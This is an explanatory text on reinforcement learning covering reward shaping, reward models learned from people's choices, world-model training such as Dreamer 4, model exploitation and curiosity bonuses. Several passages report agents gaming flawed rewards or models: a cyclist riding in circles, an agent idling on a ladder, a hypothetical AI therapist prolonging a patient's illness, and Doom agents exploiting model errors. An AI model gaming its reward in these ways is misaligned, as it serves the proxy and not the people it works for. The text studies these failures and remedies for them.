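A much smaller reward for waiting can also keep the robot waiting forever. Waiting one more step earns that reward but delays the final reward of 1, which reduces its discounted value by 1 − γ. The robot therefore never stops waiting if the reward for each step is above 0.1 at γ = 0.9, or above 0.01 at γ = 0.99. If the reward for waiting is instead updated to match the robot's current estimate V, the target for waiting at γ = 0.9 becomes V + 0.9V = 1.9V. This gives a loop gain of 1.9, so the estimate grows without limit.

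### Paying for progress

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published the standard repair in 1999. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds to the real reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is *potential-based shaping*. With Φ = 0.9 in the third cell and 0 after the episode ends, each step of waiting gives a reward of 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.09, for a discounted total of −0.9 over an endless wait. Finishing gives 1 + 0 − 0.9 = 0.1. The difference is 1, the same as under the real reward alone.

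The repair works because the payments cancel along any path:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The robot gains a state's potential, which is set by the forecast, as extra reward when it enters the state and loses it when it leaves. The total left over depends only on where the robot started, which no action can change, so the best policy stays the same however bad the forecast is. The potential must be zero once the episode ends, because the robot never leaves the final state and would keep any extra reward it received there.

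Unless the value of the state an agent leaves is subtracted from its reward, the agent can collect the same credit again and again. In a 1998 experiment by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, a simulated cyclist was rewarded for moving closer to its goal and learned to ride in circles. A *potential-based* reward would have subtracted what the cyclist gained by approaching the goal when it moved away again. *Perceptual Values from Observation* (2019) trains agents on values learned from watching alone. It notes that an agent that directly maximises such a value can get stuck wherever the value is wrong, and tries the potential-based form as an alternative.

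Murphy also cites a result that, for agents with a table of values, shaping has the same effect as starting the table at Φ. The forecast then acts as an initial guess, which the agent corrects as it receives real rewards.

A related problem appears when the parts of a single program pay each other. *The Credit Assignment Problem* (Demski, 2019) describes classifier systems, in which many small procedures compete for influence. Under an early scheme called the *bucket brigade*, a procedure that produces a good output earns money and passes some of it to the procedure that activated it, which then passes some to the one that activated it, and so on. This supports useful chains of procedures, but also parasites, which accumulate money by activating useful procedures without contributing anything.

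Suppose a useful procedure is worth 0.9 and passes 0.81 in credit to whatever activated it. A parasite that runs just before the useful procedure gets the 0.81, even if the useful procedure would have run anyway. Under the shaping formula, the parasite would get 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.09, because the prospects were just as good before it acted. But this works only if the forecast already reflected those prospects, and Demski reports that the parasite problem proved difficult to solve.

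### Shaping with the agent's own estimates

The ideal potential is the true value of each state under the best policy. With Φ = 1 in the third cell, finishing earns a shaped reward of 0 and each step of waiting earns −0.1, so even a robot that looks only one step ahead makes the right choice. But an agent that knew these values would have nothing left to learn. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the agent's current estimate of them, multiplied by a constant k.

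The potential now changes during training, so the cancellation is no longer automatic. If the robot receives credit for entering a cell whose potential is 0.9, and that potential falls to 0.5 before the robot leaves, the robot keeps part of the credit. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that the best policy stays the same even if the potential never settles, provided that the credit for each move is calculated from the potentials the two states had when the agent entered them. Adamczyk and colleagues note that this work mainly tested random potentials and did not show faster learning.

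Bootstrapped shaping changes the potential between training updates, so it needs its own proof. Adamczyk and colleagues show that a table of values converges if

−1 < k < (1 − γ)/(1 + γ)

The estimates settle at the true values divided by 1 + k. Within each state, shaping lowers the estimate for every action by the same amount, so the ranking of actions is correct.

The permitted range of k is narrow, with an upper limit of about 0.053 at γ = 0.9 and 0.005 at γ = 0.99. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the robot shuttles between two cells, one overestimated by 1 and the other underestimated by 1. The error in the first cell's new target is −k − 0.9(1 + k). With k = 0.05 this is −0.995, so the errors change sign and slowly shrink. With k = 0.1 it is −1.09, so they grow.

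In practice, values of k far above the proven limit worked. In a test on a small grid with γ = 0.8, learning was fastest with k at about three times the limit, taking roughly 20% fewer steps. On 40 Atari games with γ = 0.99, the best overall setting was k ≈ 2, about 400 times the limit. This is probably because the proof assumes each update replaces the old estimate completely, while a neural network moves only a small part of the way to its target. If the shuttling robot closes a tenth of each gap, then even with k = 2 an error of 1 becomes 0.9 − 0.47 = 0.43.

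Shaping raised the median Atari score from 45% to 60% of a human player's. With the best k for each game, scores improved by more than 10% in 21 games and got worse in 6. These counts somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because they compare the best of six settings with a single baseline.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from better rewards. Adamczyk and colleagues prove that, for the simplest value updates, shaping is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1 + k and dividing the rewards by the same number. Setting k = 2 triples the effective learning rate in this case, and the Atari runs all used the same nominal rate. The equivalence has an extra term for the more complicated update used by the Atari agents, but larger updates may still explain part of the improvement.

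### Rewards learned from people's choices

A forecast can also get into the reward without a designer putting it there, because people's judgments already contain forecasts. A chess player who cares only about winning will still prefer a short stretch of play that captures the queen over one that doesn't, because they expect the capture to help them win. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how a common way of training reward models turns that expectation into a reward.

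The common method assumes that people choose between two clips of behaviour by comparing the total reward in each. The paper assumes instead that people also count what they expect to happen afterwards:

score = r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s_{T−1}) + V(s_T)

Here V is the person's own forecast from the last state in the clip. Suppose two one-step clips start in the same state, and one ends in state A and the other in state B. The reward for the starting state cancels, so the choice depends on V(A) − V(B). A reward model with no term for forecasts can reproduce such choices only by making its rewards for A and B differ by that amount. With unlimited data linking all the states, the learned reward equals V plus a constant. With longer clips, the model learns a mixture of reward and value.

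Marklund and colleagues prove this for any forecast, right or wrong, in an extended version of the paper. If people mistakenly expect a state to lead to a good outcome, the reward model rewards the agent for reaching that state.

A three-state example shows how little confusion between forecasts and rewards is needed to cause problems. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small chance of reaching an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move to the goal, which gives a large reward and returns it to the common state.

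With a 1% chance and a goal reward of 100, a full cycle lasts 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Staying in the intermediate state earns −1 per step, the worst possible result. But suppose the reward model scores that state at 5. Under these scores, staying earns 5 per step, while the full cycle earns only 105/102 ≈ 1.03. Any score above about 0.99 makes the agent stay.

Marklund and colleagues measure the confusion by β, the weight on the value V in the blend (1 − β)r + βV, where r is the true reward. With these numbers, the agent abandons the goal once β exceeds about 2%. They prove that for any fixed β above zero, the agent gets the worst possible result if the goal reward is large enough and the chance of moving on is small enough.

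The main practical evidence is a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. The reward model gave high rewards for climbing, and the agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. The paper also describes a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns reward whenever a patient briefly resists a compulsion. Curing the patient would end those rewards, so the therapist might keep prompting short abstentions forever.

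In these cases, as in the three-state example, the agent can't return often to the real goal but can easily repeat a promising step that gives little reward in itself. The same confusion may do little harm where the goal is easy to revisit. The proof covers only the three-state example, and the paper does not measure how much current reward models mix value into reward.

If people give feedback by judging how much each action improves or worsens the agent's prospects, the learned reward resembles a potential-based reward, so the best policy stays the same. Marklund and colleagues cite work in which Bradley Knox and colleagues confirmed this in theory but found that agents did badly in practice when the learned reward was only approximately right.

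As a remedy, the earlier paper *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) fits two functions to people's choices between clips, one for reward and one for the forecast at the end of a clip. The data can separate the two because a state's reward counts wherever the state appears before the end of a clip, while its forecast counts only at the end. The agent then trains on the reward function alone.

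The test used two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5 × 5 grid. One understood the grid, and the other wrongly believed that the robot could leave through one wall and come back in through the opposite one. They therefore made different choices, but the method recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons, a large number for a grid of 25 cells, to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

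Learning slowed further when the forecasts were large compared with the rewards. Showing people pairs of clips that end in the same state helped, because the two clips' forecasts then cancel out. This may be the most practical finding, since applying it only requires changing which clips people see.

The method also works if people ignore the future entirely, because it can set the forecasts to zero. It can fail if people judge each action against the one they wrongly believe was best. The test also favoured the method, because the simulated people chose according to the same formula the method assumes.

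### A predictor that supervises itself

People also turn means into ends. In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, Herd, Read and colleagues suggest that in the human brain, whatever reliably predicts reward becomes rewarding itself, and that this is how people come to pursue money or collect stamps. They argue that hardwiring an agent's goals would prevent this, but that the agent might then misread those goals as its understanding of the world changes.

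In 2022, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on models of the brain, proposed a way the brain could use forecasts in place of outcomes. His hypothesis starts with a *short-term predictor*, a circuit that learns to predict a supervising signal a fraction of a second ahead. Its input, the context, includes what the animal senses, thinks and plans. Adding a switch that selects the source of the supervising signal turns the circuit into a *long-term predictor*.

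If food arrives and there are too few digestive enzymes, for example, innate circuits in the brainstem force production up. If production has run for a long time and no food has come, they force it down. In this *override mode*, the supervising signal is outside evidence, and the predictor learns from any mismatch.

The rest of the time the circuit is in *defer-to-predictor mode*, and the predictor's output becomes its own supervising signal. If the context stays the same, the output a moment later is also the same, so there is no error and the prediction doesn't change, whether it is right or wrong. The loop gain is exactly one. An ordinary discounted value estimate, by contrast, would shrink while the agent waited without reward.

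If the context changes, the new output serves as the target for the old one, as in temporal-difference learning. Over many repetitions, the circuit learns to output whatever the next override will be, or its average if the override is uncertain. Byrnes argues that this learning need not take one repetition per time step. The thought "I'm getting lunch" is present both on the bus and at the first bite, so a correction at the first bite also changes the prediction on the bus. Shared parameters, which made a value estimate diverge in the previous section, speed up learning here.

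Byrnes applies the same design to motivation. Someone who feels cold and goes upstairs for a sweater gets no warmth on the way. In his account, a forecast of warmth serves as the reward during the walk and keeps the person going until the sweater warms them.

This raises the problem of the waiting robot again. If a forecast can motivate, why doesn't a person just sit and imagine cake? Byrnes answers that the brain learns to tell plans from fantasies because plans more often lead to cake, so moving from a daydream to a plan feels better than continuing to daydream. He adds that fantasies can trigger real pleasure, which would explain why people never give them up.

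Byrnes's evidence is mostly indirect. People salivate before they eat and can't salivate at will, which fits a predictor trained by innate circuits. Fruit flies have small learning modules that also use dopamine as a training signal, and the wiring between the striatum and the brainstem seems to contain suitable loops. He also cites the psychiatrist David Burns's story of standing on a tall ladder as a teenager until his fear of heights suddenly vanished after about 15 minutes. In Byrnes's reading, the fear persisted because the context did not change, until the brainstem overrode the fear, which corrected the predictor. The story fits the model but would also fit other accounts of exposure therapy. Byrnes says he has no decisive proof, and he had not simulated the circuit.

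One critic objected that a repeating output can be as stable as a constant one. If the predictor looks 0.3 seconds ahead, any signal that repeats every 0.3 seconds also matches its own supervisor perfectly. Byrnes replied that a fixed context should produce a fixed output as long as the connections change slowly. The critic countered that real neurons can fire rhythmically on constant input, and suggested that epileptic seizures might be this kind of loop running out of control.

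Another objection was that the predictor's output affects which override comes next. Suppose enzyme production can range from 0 to 10, and the output is 2. That is usually too much, so 90% of overrides set production to 0 and 10% set it to 10. Their average is 1, so the predictor learns to lower its output. At 1.7 there is less overproduction, and the shares become 83% and 17%. The average is now 1.7, so learning stops. Byrnes used these numbers to argue that the output is still a prediction once the circuit settles, but he conceded that the word "prediction" might mislead, since the circuit helps bring about what it predicts. He also described an extreme case in which every override copies the current output. The circuit would then keep its random starting value forever and appear to be right every time.

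A third critic questioned Byrnes's claim that his model could fit almost any finding about dopamine neurons, since a theory that fits every result predicts very little. This flexibility seems to be the model's most serious weakness. The logic of the loop is sound, but we don't yet know whether brains contain it.

### Rewards measured against expectations

An agent can also subtract a forecast from its reward, so that an outcome is rewarding only if it beats expectations. In *The pursuit of happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) used simulations to study why people get used to good fortune and compare what they have with what they might have. Each agent's reward depended on the task's reward and on how that compared with what the agent had come to expect and with a standard it aspired to.

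Comparing rewards with an aspiration can help because it makes an agent explore. Suppose three levers give rewards of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and an agent starts with all its estimates at zero and always pulls the lever with the highest estimate. If it learns from the rewards themselves, it pulls the first lever, raises that estimate to 0.5 and never tries the others. If it subtracts an aspiration of 1 from each reward, the first lever yields −0.5, which is worse than the zero it still expects from the others. It therefore tries all three and settles on the third, which has the highest estimate at −0.1.

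If the agent measures each lever only against the reward that lever usually gives, all three end up yielding zero, and the agent has no reason to prefer the best one. Measuring all three against the same standard preserves the differences between them.

Dubey and colleagues found that agents with these relative rewards were less happy than agents with ordinary rewards, but learned faster and did better in a wide range of environments. Comparisons encouraged exploration, and expectations helped most where rewards were rare or the environment kept changing. But constant comparison and too many similar options made the agents dissatisfied and hurt their performance (*Always wanting more makes humans better learners*, Advanced Science News). For example, if a hundred levers all give a reward of about 0.9, the agent above would pull every one before settling and gain almost nothing by it.

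Comparing rewards with an aspiration can even change which plan is best, because the amounts the agent subtracts are never added back. Suppose the corridor robot starts in the first cell, subtracts an aspiration of 0.5 from the reward at every step, and can also quit at once for a reward of 0. Driving to the charger yields −0.5 − 0.45 + 0.405 = −0.545, while quitting yields −0.5. The robot therefore quits, although the trip is worth 0.81 under the real reward.

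## Policies trained inside a learned world model

The agents in the previous sections learned from real events, even if their predictions distorted what they learned. An agent with a world model can also train on events it has only predicted, which gives it fewer chances to correct mistakes against real events.

### One cycle of latent imagination

The best-known agents of this kind are the Dreamer family, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2020. They train in the world model's latent states and don't need to generate images. *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026) calls this *latent imagination* and describes it as the standard approach to reinforcement learning with a world model.

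*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. It first learns a world model from recorded play, then learns to predict the players' actions and rewards. Its policy is then improved using only rollouts generated by the world model, while the world model and reward model stay frozen.

If the corridor robot replaces the Minecraft player, one cycle of this last phase starts from a short recording that ends in the first cell. An encoder compresses the frames into a latent state, and the cycle uses no real data after that. The policy chooses to move forward, the world model predicts the next latent state, and the policy chooses its next action from that prediction. This repeats for a fixed number of steps, producing a sequence called a *rollout*. The reward model assigns a reward to each step,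 and the value function estimates the return that would follow the last step.

The agent combines these numbers into a training target called the *λ-return*, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as

Rₜ = r̂ₜ + γ[(1 − λ)V(zₜ₊₁) + λRₜ₊₁]

Here z is a latent state, r̂ is a predicted reward, and λ sets how much the target relies on the rest of the rollout rather than on the value estimate for the next state. At the end of the rollout, R equals V.

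Suppose the rollout goes from the first cell to the third, the predicted rewards are 0, and the value estimates for the three cells are 0.6, 0.7 and 1.0. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, the target for the second cell is 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9. The target for the first is 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.72, which is 0.12 above its current estimate. This difference is called the *advantage*. Because it is positive, training makes moving forward more likely and raises the first cell's estimate towards 0.72.

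| Quantity | Source | The agent's own prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| Opening frames | Recording | No |
| Opening latent state | Learned encoder, applied to real frames | Partly |
| Actions | Current policy | No, but the agent's own choice |
| Later latent states | World model | Yes |
| Rewards | Reward model | Yes |
| Value estimates | Value function | Yes |
| Target and advantage | Calculated from the rewards and values | Yes |

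If the world model wrongly puts a charger behind the wall of the first cell, the target for driving at the wall is 1 and the advantage is 0.4, and nothing in the cycle can reveal the mistake.

Dreamer 4 has several safeguards against this. Half of its training sequences are selected to show players completing a task. A world model trained on those would predict success too often, so Dreamer 4 trains its world model only on the unselected half. A penalty keeps the policy close to a frozen copy that imitates the human players. The policy update uses only the sign of each advantage, so a large imagined reward has no more influence than a small one.

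Hafner and colleagues trained the agent on 2,541 hours of recorded play, without letting it practise in the game. They then tested it in 1,000 one-hour episodes. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of them, compared with 11% for an agent made by fine-tuning a large vision-language model to imitate the players. It found a diamond, which takes experienced human players about 20 minutes, in 0.7% of episodes. No earlier agent had found one after learning from recordings alone.

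A person playing inside the world model could complete 14 of 16 tasks, compared with 5 in the best earlier model tested. However, its context covered only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason. A policy can therefore improve in a flawed model. Murphy attributes this to an expressive model and large, diverse training data, and notes that the model is slower to sample from than earlier Dreamer models.

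### How a policy exploits its model

*Model exploitation* means choosing behaviour that looks good only because the world model is wrong. Small errors create many opportunities for this, because each prediction becomes the input for the next. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, a 15-step rollout has an 86% chance of being entirely correct, a 100-step rollout 37%, and a 500-step rollout 0.7%.

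Training also steers the policy towards model errors that raise the predicted reward. Suppose 1% of imagined drives end in a false success. A drive picked at random would rarely be one of them, but a batch of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and training reinforces the drives that score highest. This resembles the maximisation bias of Q-learning, where picking the highest estimate turns random errors into a systematic overestimate. As the policy moves towards these drives, it also leaves the situations that the recordings covered, so the model's predictions become less accurate.

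In the classic demonstration, *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a learned model of the video game Doom. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs disappear after launch. It could read all of the model's hidden states, which made such flaws easier to find. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), a later version of the work, reports that an agent trained with almost no randomness in the predictions usually got a perfect score of 2,100 in the model but did worse than random play in the real game. Making the predictions more random helped, probably because it made tricks that need one exact sequence of predictions less reliable.

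A wrong value estimate can do the same damage as a wrongly predicted event. *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that mix real and simulated experience. Its *hallucinated value hypothesis* is that such agents go wrong when they train the value of a real state towards the value of a simulated one. Suppose the model sometimes predicts that the robot will end up inside a wall. The robot has never been there, so its value estimate for that state is arbitrary, say 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target for the neighbouring real cell is then 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Real trips can lower the neighbouring cell's estimate again, but they can't correct the estimate for the inside of the wall because the robot can never go there.

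Their remedy runs the model backwards. It starts from a state the agent has visited, predicts which states and actions could have led there, and updates those earlier states using the whole sequence of rewards. The value at the end of the sequence always belongs to a real state. If a predicted earlier state is impossible, the agent learns a value for a place it will never visit, which does little harm. In an environment designed to test the hypothesis, this method worked despite an imperfect model while three other variants failed, and three standard benchmarks showed the same pattern. However, a backward model is harder to define, because the most likely previous state depends on the policy. The researchers partly avoided this by collecting the model's data under one fixed policy.

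Dreamer also estimates the value of the last imagined state in each rollout. This estimate isn't arbitrary, because the value function was trained on such states, but the same world model generated the training targets.

### Why almost every imperfect model is exploitable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a paper from May 2026, asks whether a good enough model could rule exploitation out. It defines exploitation by the order in which a model ranks policies, and not by the size of the model's errors. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π in the real environment and Ĵ(π) its expected return in the model. The model is *exploitable* if there are two policies π and π′ for which

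J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

Suppose two routes have true values of 0.80 and 0.70. A model that estimates them at 0.40 and 0.30 is off by 0.40 on each, but it is safe by this definition because it ranks the better route first. If a model instead estimates them at 0.74 and 0.76, it is off by only 0.06 on each, but it is exploitable because it ranks the worse route first.

The main theorem applies to any set that contains some policy and every small adjustment to its action probabilities, provided the policies in the set are not all equally good in reality. On such a set, a model either ranks all the policies correctly, rates them all equally good, or reverses the order of at least one pair. This holds even if the set includes only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones.

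The proof compares how small changes to a policy affect its real and predicted returns. If a change raises the real return but lowers the predicted one, the policies before and after it are a reversed pair. If no such change exists anywhere, the two returns always improve in the same direction, and the paper shows that they must then rank every pair of policies the same way. This step relies on the return being a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so its behaviour in a small region determines its behaviour everywhere.

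Joar Skalse and colleagues had proved a similar theorem about reward hacking in 2022, but they also showed that if the designer chooses from a finite list of policies, then under mild conditions there is always a different, non-trivial reward that never reverses the true order. The 2026 paper shows that world models lack this guarantee. In its counterexample, the same conditions hold, but every model that ranks the policies differently, and doesn't treat them all as equal, reverses some pair. Rewards are easier to adjust because they can take any value and a policy's return is a weighted sum of them. Changing one transition probability affects how often the agent visits every later state, and the probabilities must still sum to one.

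A weaker guarantee is possible if small reversals are acceptable. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces in any single step. Then no reversal is larger than ε in both reality and the model as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is no longer than the *safe horizon*

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]/2

With ε = 1, the reward for one perfect step, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ.

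| Largest one-step error δ | Safe horizon at ε = 1 | Highest safe γ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.2 steps | 0.76 |
| 1% | 11 steps | 0.91 |
| 0.1% | 33 steps | 0.97 |
| 0.01% | 101 steps | 0.99 |

Planning about ten times further ahead requires a model a hundred times more accurate. Dreamer 4 uses γ = 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of 333 steps. At that horizon, the formula would require a one-step error below about nine in a million.

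The theorem doesn't show how much an agent loses in practice. The reversed pair might be worth 0.8000 and 0.7999, and training might never compare the two. The safe horizon assumes the worst arrangement of errors, and most models will do better. The results also assume finite numbers of states and actions. Dreamer 4 almost certainly falls outside the guarantee, yet training in its model still improved its play.

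### Hallucinated success in robot learning

Robot experiments give a better idea of how serious the problem is in practice. They use *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models typically learn from human demonstrations and then improve through reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning would need too many trials on a physical robot, so several groups run it in a world model that generates video.

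*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a typical failure, in which the gripper picks up an object in the generated video but the same actions on the real robot miss it. A separate network judges success from the generated frames, so the policy gets a reward for the miss. Longer videos are less accurate. On a standard measure of visual difference, the error of WoVR's own world model rose from 0.047 for 128-frame rollouts to 0.091 for 512-frame rollouts.

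The main test of WoVR was LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks in which the simulator stands in for reality. Each policy started with one demonstration per task, and each method could use 2,500 further trajectories from the simulator. The starting policy succeeded 40.5% of the time. Reinforcement learning directly on the extra trajectories raised this to 44.6%. WMPO, an earlier method that trains in a video world model, reached 50.9%, and WoVR reached 69.5%. On the longest tasks, WMPO didn't improve on the starting policy's 13.8%, while WoVR reached 35.8%.

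Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, train another network to detect hallucinations. It learns from generated clips that the researchers have compared with what really happened, and gives each new clip a score H between 0 and 1. The method then reduces the reward R to

R̂ = (1 − αH)R

With α = 0.3, an apparent success with a hallucination score of 0.5 receives a reward of 0.85 instead of 1. On 50 clips labelled by people, the detector scored a hallucinated clip above an accurate one about 94% of the time. A measure of image quality alone did so 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so a sharp image doesn't indicate a correct prediction.

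| Average success rate | Starting policy | WMPO | WoVR | HaWMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, four groups of tasks (Jiang and colleagues) | 40.5% | 50.9% | 69.5% | – |
| LIBERO, three groups of tasks (Chen and colleagues) | 48.7% | 56.8% | 60.9% | 63.7% |
| Franka robot arm, three tasks | 51.1% | 64.5% | 80.0% | – |
| Piper robot arm, three tasks | 15.5% | 18.9% | 28.9% | – |
| G1 robot, two tasks | 67.5% | – | 72.5% | 80.0% |

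The two LIBERO rows are not comparable, partly because Chen and colleagues ran WoVR without the step that updates its world model. Their penalty raised success by 8 points on one group of tasks and 2.6 on another, but lowered it by 2.4 on the third, where a stronger penalty worked better. On the G1 robot, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 trials and WoVR in 29 of 40, a difference that could easily be chance.

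The penalty also has a built-in limit. With α = 0.3, even a completely hallucinated success earns 0.7, more than an accurately predicted failure.

### Remedies

Shorter rollouts leave less time for errors to build up. WoVR starts some rollouts from recorded frames just before the point where the policy tends to fail. Without this step, average success on two groups of LIBERO tasks fell from 82.5% to 79.7%.

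*WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) extended the idea to a task in which a robot packs a phone in four stages. If each stage succeeds half the time, only one full rollout in eight reaches the fourth stage, and by then it depends on a long stretch of generated video. WoVR+ starts a quarter of its rollouts at the beginning of each stage, from recorded states, and rewards completion of that stage alone. Success on the whole task rose from 30% to 75%. Shorter rollouts explain only part of the gain, because the policy also got more practice on late stages and more frequent rewards.

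In Dreamer-type agents, shorter rollouts make the target rely more on the value estimate at the end of the rollout, which leaves it more exposed to the problems of bootstrapping.

*Penalties for disagreement* make the agent avoid places where the model is likely to be wrong. The designer trains several world models on the same data and subtracts the spread of their predictions from the reward. If five models predict rewards of 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0 for driving at a wall, the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so subtracting one standard deviation leaves 0.11. Two methods from 2020 made this approach popular. MOPO, by Tianhe Yu and colleagues, lowers the reward this way, while MOReL, by Rahul Kidambi and colleagues, ends the rollout when uncertainty passes a threshold. In simulated movement tasks, MOPO mostly outperformed a similar method without the penalty.

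The penalty can miss errors because models trained on the same data can make the same mistake. If all five wrongly predict an open door in the wall, the penalty is zero. The agent also avoids unfamiliar places that the models predict correctly, just as a pessimistic value function keeps an agent close to its logged data.

Disagreement between models can also show where a model needs correcting. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes asking people which of two predicted events is more realistic. The question must be about realism, not success, because someone judging success might prefer a robot that reaches its goal through a wall. Training then raises the model's probability for the preferred event relative to the other. If the model gives a plausible move a probability of 0.2 and a move through the wall 0.6, it predicts the correct judgment with probability 0.2/(0.2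 + 0.6) = 25%, and training raises this probability. RENEW asks most of its questions about events on which several models disagree.

With 1,600 comparisons, RENEW raised the share of correctly predicted moves in 10 × 10 mazes from 87.6% to 97.2%, while spreading the comparisons evenly raised it to 93.2%. If errors were independent, RENEW's improvement would raise the chance of an entirely correct 20-step rollout from 7% to 57%. In the puzzle game Sokoban, RENEW improved the model, while evenly spread comparisons made it worse.

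These figures measure prediction accuracy, not how well a policy trained in the repaired model performs. A program that knew the true rules replaced the human judges. Each comparison also carries little information. Learning a model from scratch took about a million comparisons to match or beat the accuracy achieved with 1,000 observed moves.

*Fresh real data* has the clearest evidence among the three remedies. WoVR trains its first world model on 1,500 trajectories from the starting policy, improves the policy in imagination, and then updates the model with 1,000 trajectories from the improved policy. Jiang and colleagues compared this with a model trained on the same total number of trajectories, all from the starting policy. The success rate was 82.5% with the update and 77.5% without it. Increasing the starting policy's data from 1,500 to 2,500 trajectories had added only 1.7 percentage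 points.

The training curves suggest why. Before the update, success in the world model could keep rising while success in the benchmark's simulator lagged behind, which is consistent with the policy exploiting the model. After the update, the two success rates moved closer together. The improved policy had collected data in the situations where it now relied on the model. *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026) applies the same principle throughout training, updating an agent's latent world model with new real experience.

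### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

A different error can arise when one network predicts both what will happen and what to do. Murphy points out that in a large language model, the policy and the world model are the same network. In *Shaking the foundations* (2021), Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind showed that such a sequence model can wrongly treat its own actions as evidence about the world, which they call a delusion.

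Suppose the charger is equally likely to be at the end of the left or the right corridor. The model has learned from recordings of drivers who knew where it was and chose the correct corridor 90% of the time. In those recordings, a left turn means that the charger is on the left with probability

(0.5 × 0.9)/(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%

Now the model drives, with no information about where the charger is, and turns left at random. If it treats this turn like one of the recorded ones, it assigns a 90% probability to the charger being on the left, although the true probability is still 50%. If it has to confirm its choice at two more junctions and turns left each time, the probability it assigns rises to 99.9%, even though it hasn't observed anything new.

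The solution is to treat the model's own actions as *interventions*, which means updating its beliefs only on what it observes after acting. Ortega and colleagues showed that a model can learn this in training if an expert corrects the actions it chooses, instead of only supplying recordings. As a related precaution, Dreamer 4 hides the current task from the part of the network that predicts the world. Otherwise, that part could learn that recordings labelled with the diamond task often end with a diamond, and predict one no matter what the agent did.

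## Rewards for surprise, learning and certainty

A policy trained on a world model's predictions exploits the model's errors. In the real world, the same errors show where an agent still has something to learn, so designers often reward it for going there. Such a bonus can get a robot to explore a building long before it finds a charger. But some events stay unpredictable however often the agent observes them, and a poorly designed bonus keeps rewarding the agent for observing them.

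### Paying for prediction errors

The simplest bonus is the size of the error in the agent's forecast of its next observation. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, used this form, up to a scaling factor:

r = ½‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here φ(s′) is a list of features that a network extracts from the next image, and φ̂(s′) is the world model's prediction of those features. Once the model has learned a corridor, it predicts the features there correctly, so the bonus disappears and the agent moves on.

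The choice of features matters because most of what a camera records is irrelevant. A robot that forecasts every pixel could watch leaves moving in the wind forever. Pathak and colleagues therefore trained the feature network to predict, from two consecutive images, which action the agent took between them. Leaves don't help with that prediction, so training doesn't push the network to represent them.

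In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested how well agents perform when such a bonus is their only reward. They trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, without giving them the game's score or a signal that an episode had ended. Agents with Pathak's features scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games, and agents that took their features from an untrained random network did so in 70%.

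In Breakout, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes less familiar the longer the player keeps the ball in play, and losing all lives brings back the familiar full wall, so curiosity favours good play. In some other games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than one acting at random. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity often rewards the same play as the score because game designers use novelty to lead players onwards. If so, success in these games is weaker evidence that curiosity would help in environments that nobody designed.

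### The noisy television

Suppose the robot can visit a door that is always open or a machine that tosses a fair coin. It forecasts each outcome as a number from 0 ("closed" or "tails") to 1 ("open" or "heads"). It starts by expecting the door to be closed, and each visit halves the gap between its forecast and the truth. Its forecast for the coin is already 0.5, the correct probability of heads, so the squared error is 0.25 whichever side comes up.

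| Visit | Squared error, door | Squared error, coin | Learning progress, door | Learning progress, coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Total over all visits | 1.33 | no limit | 1.00 | 0 |

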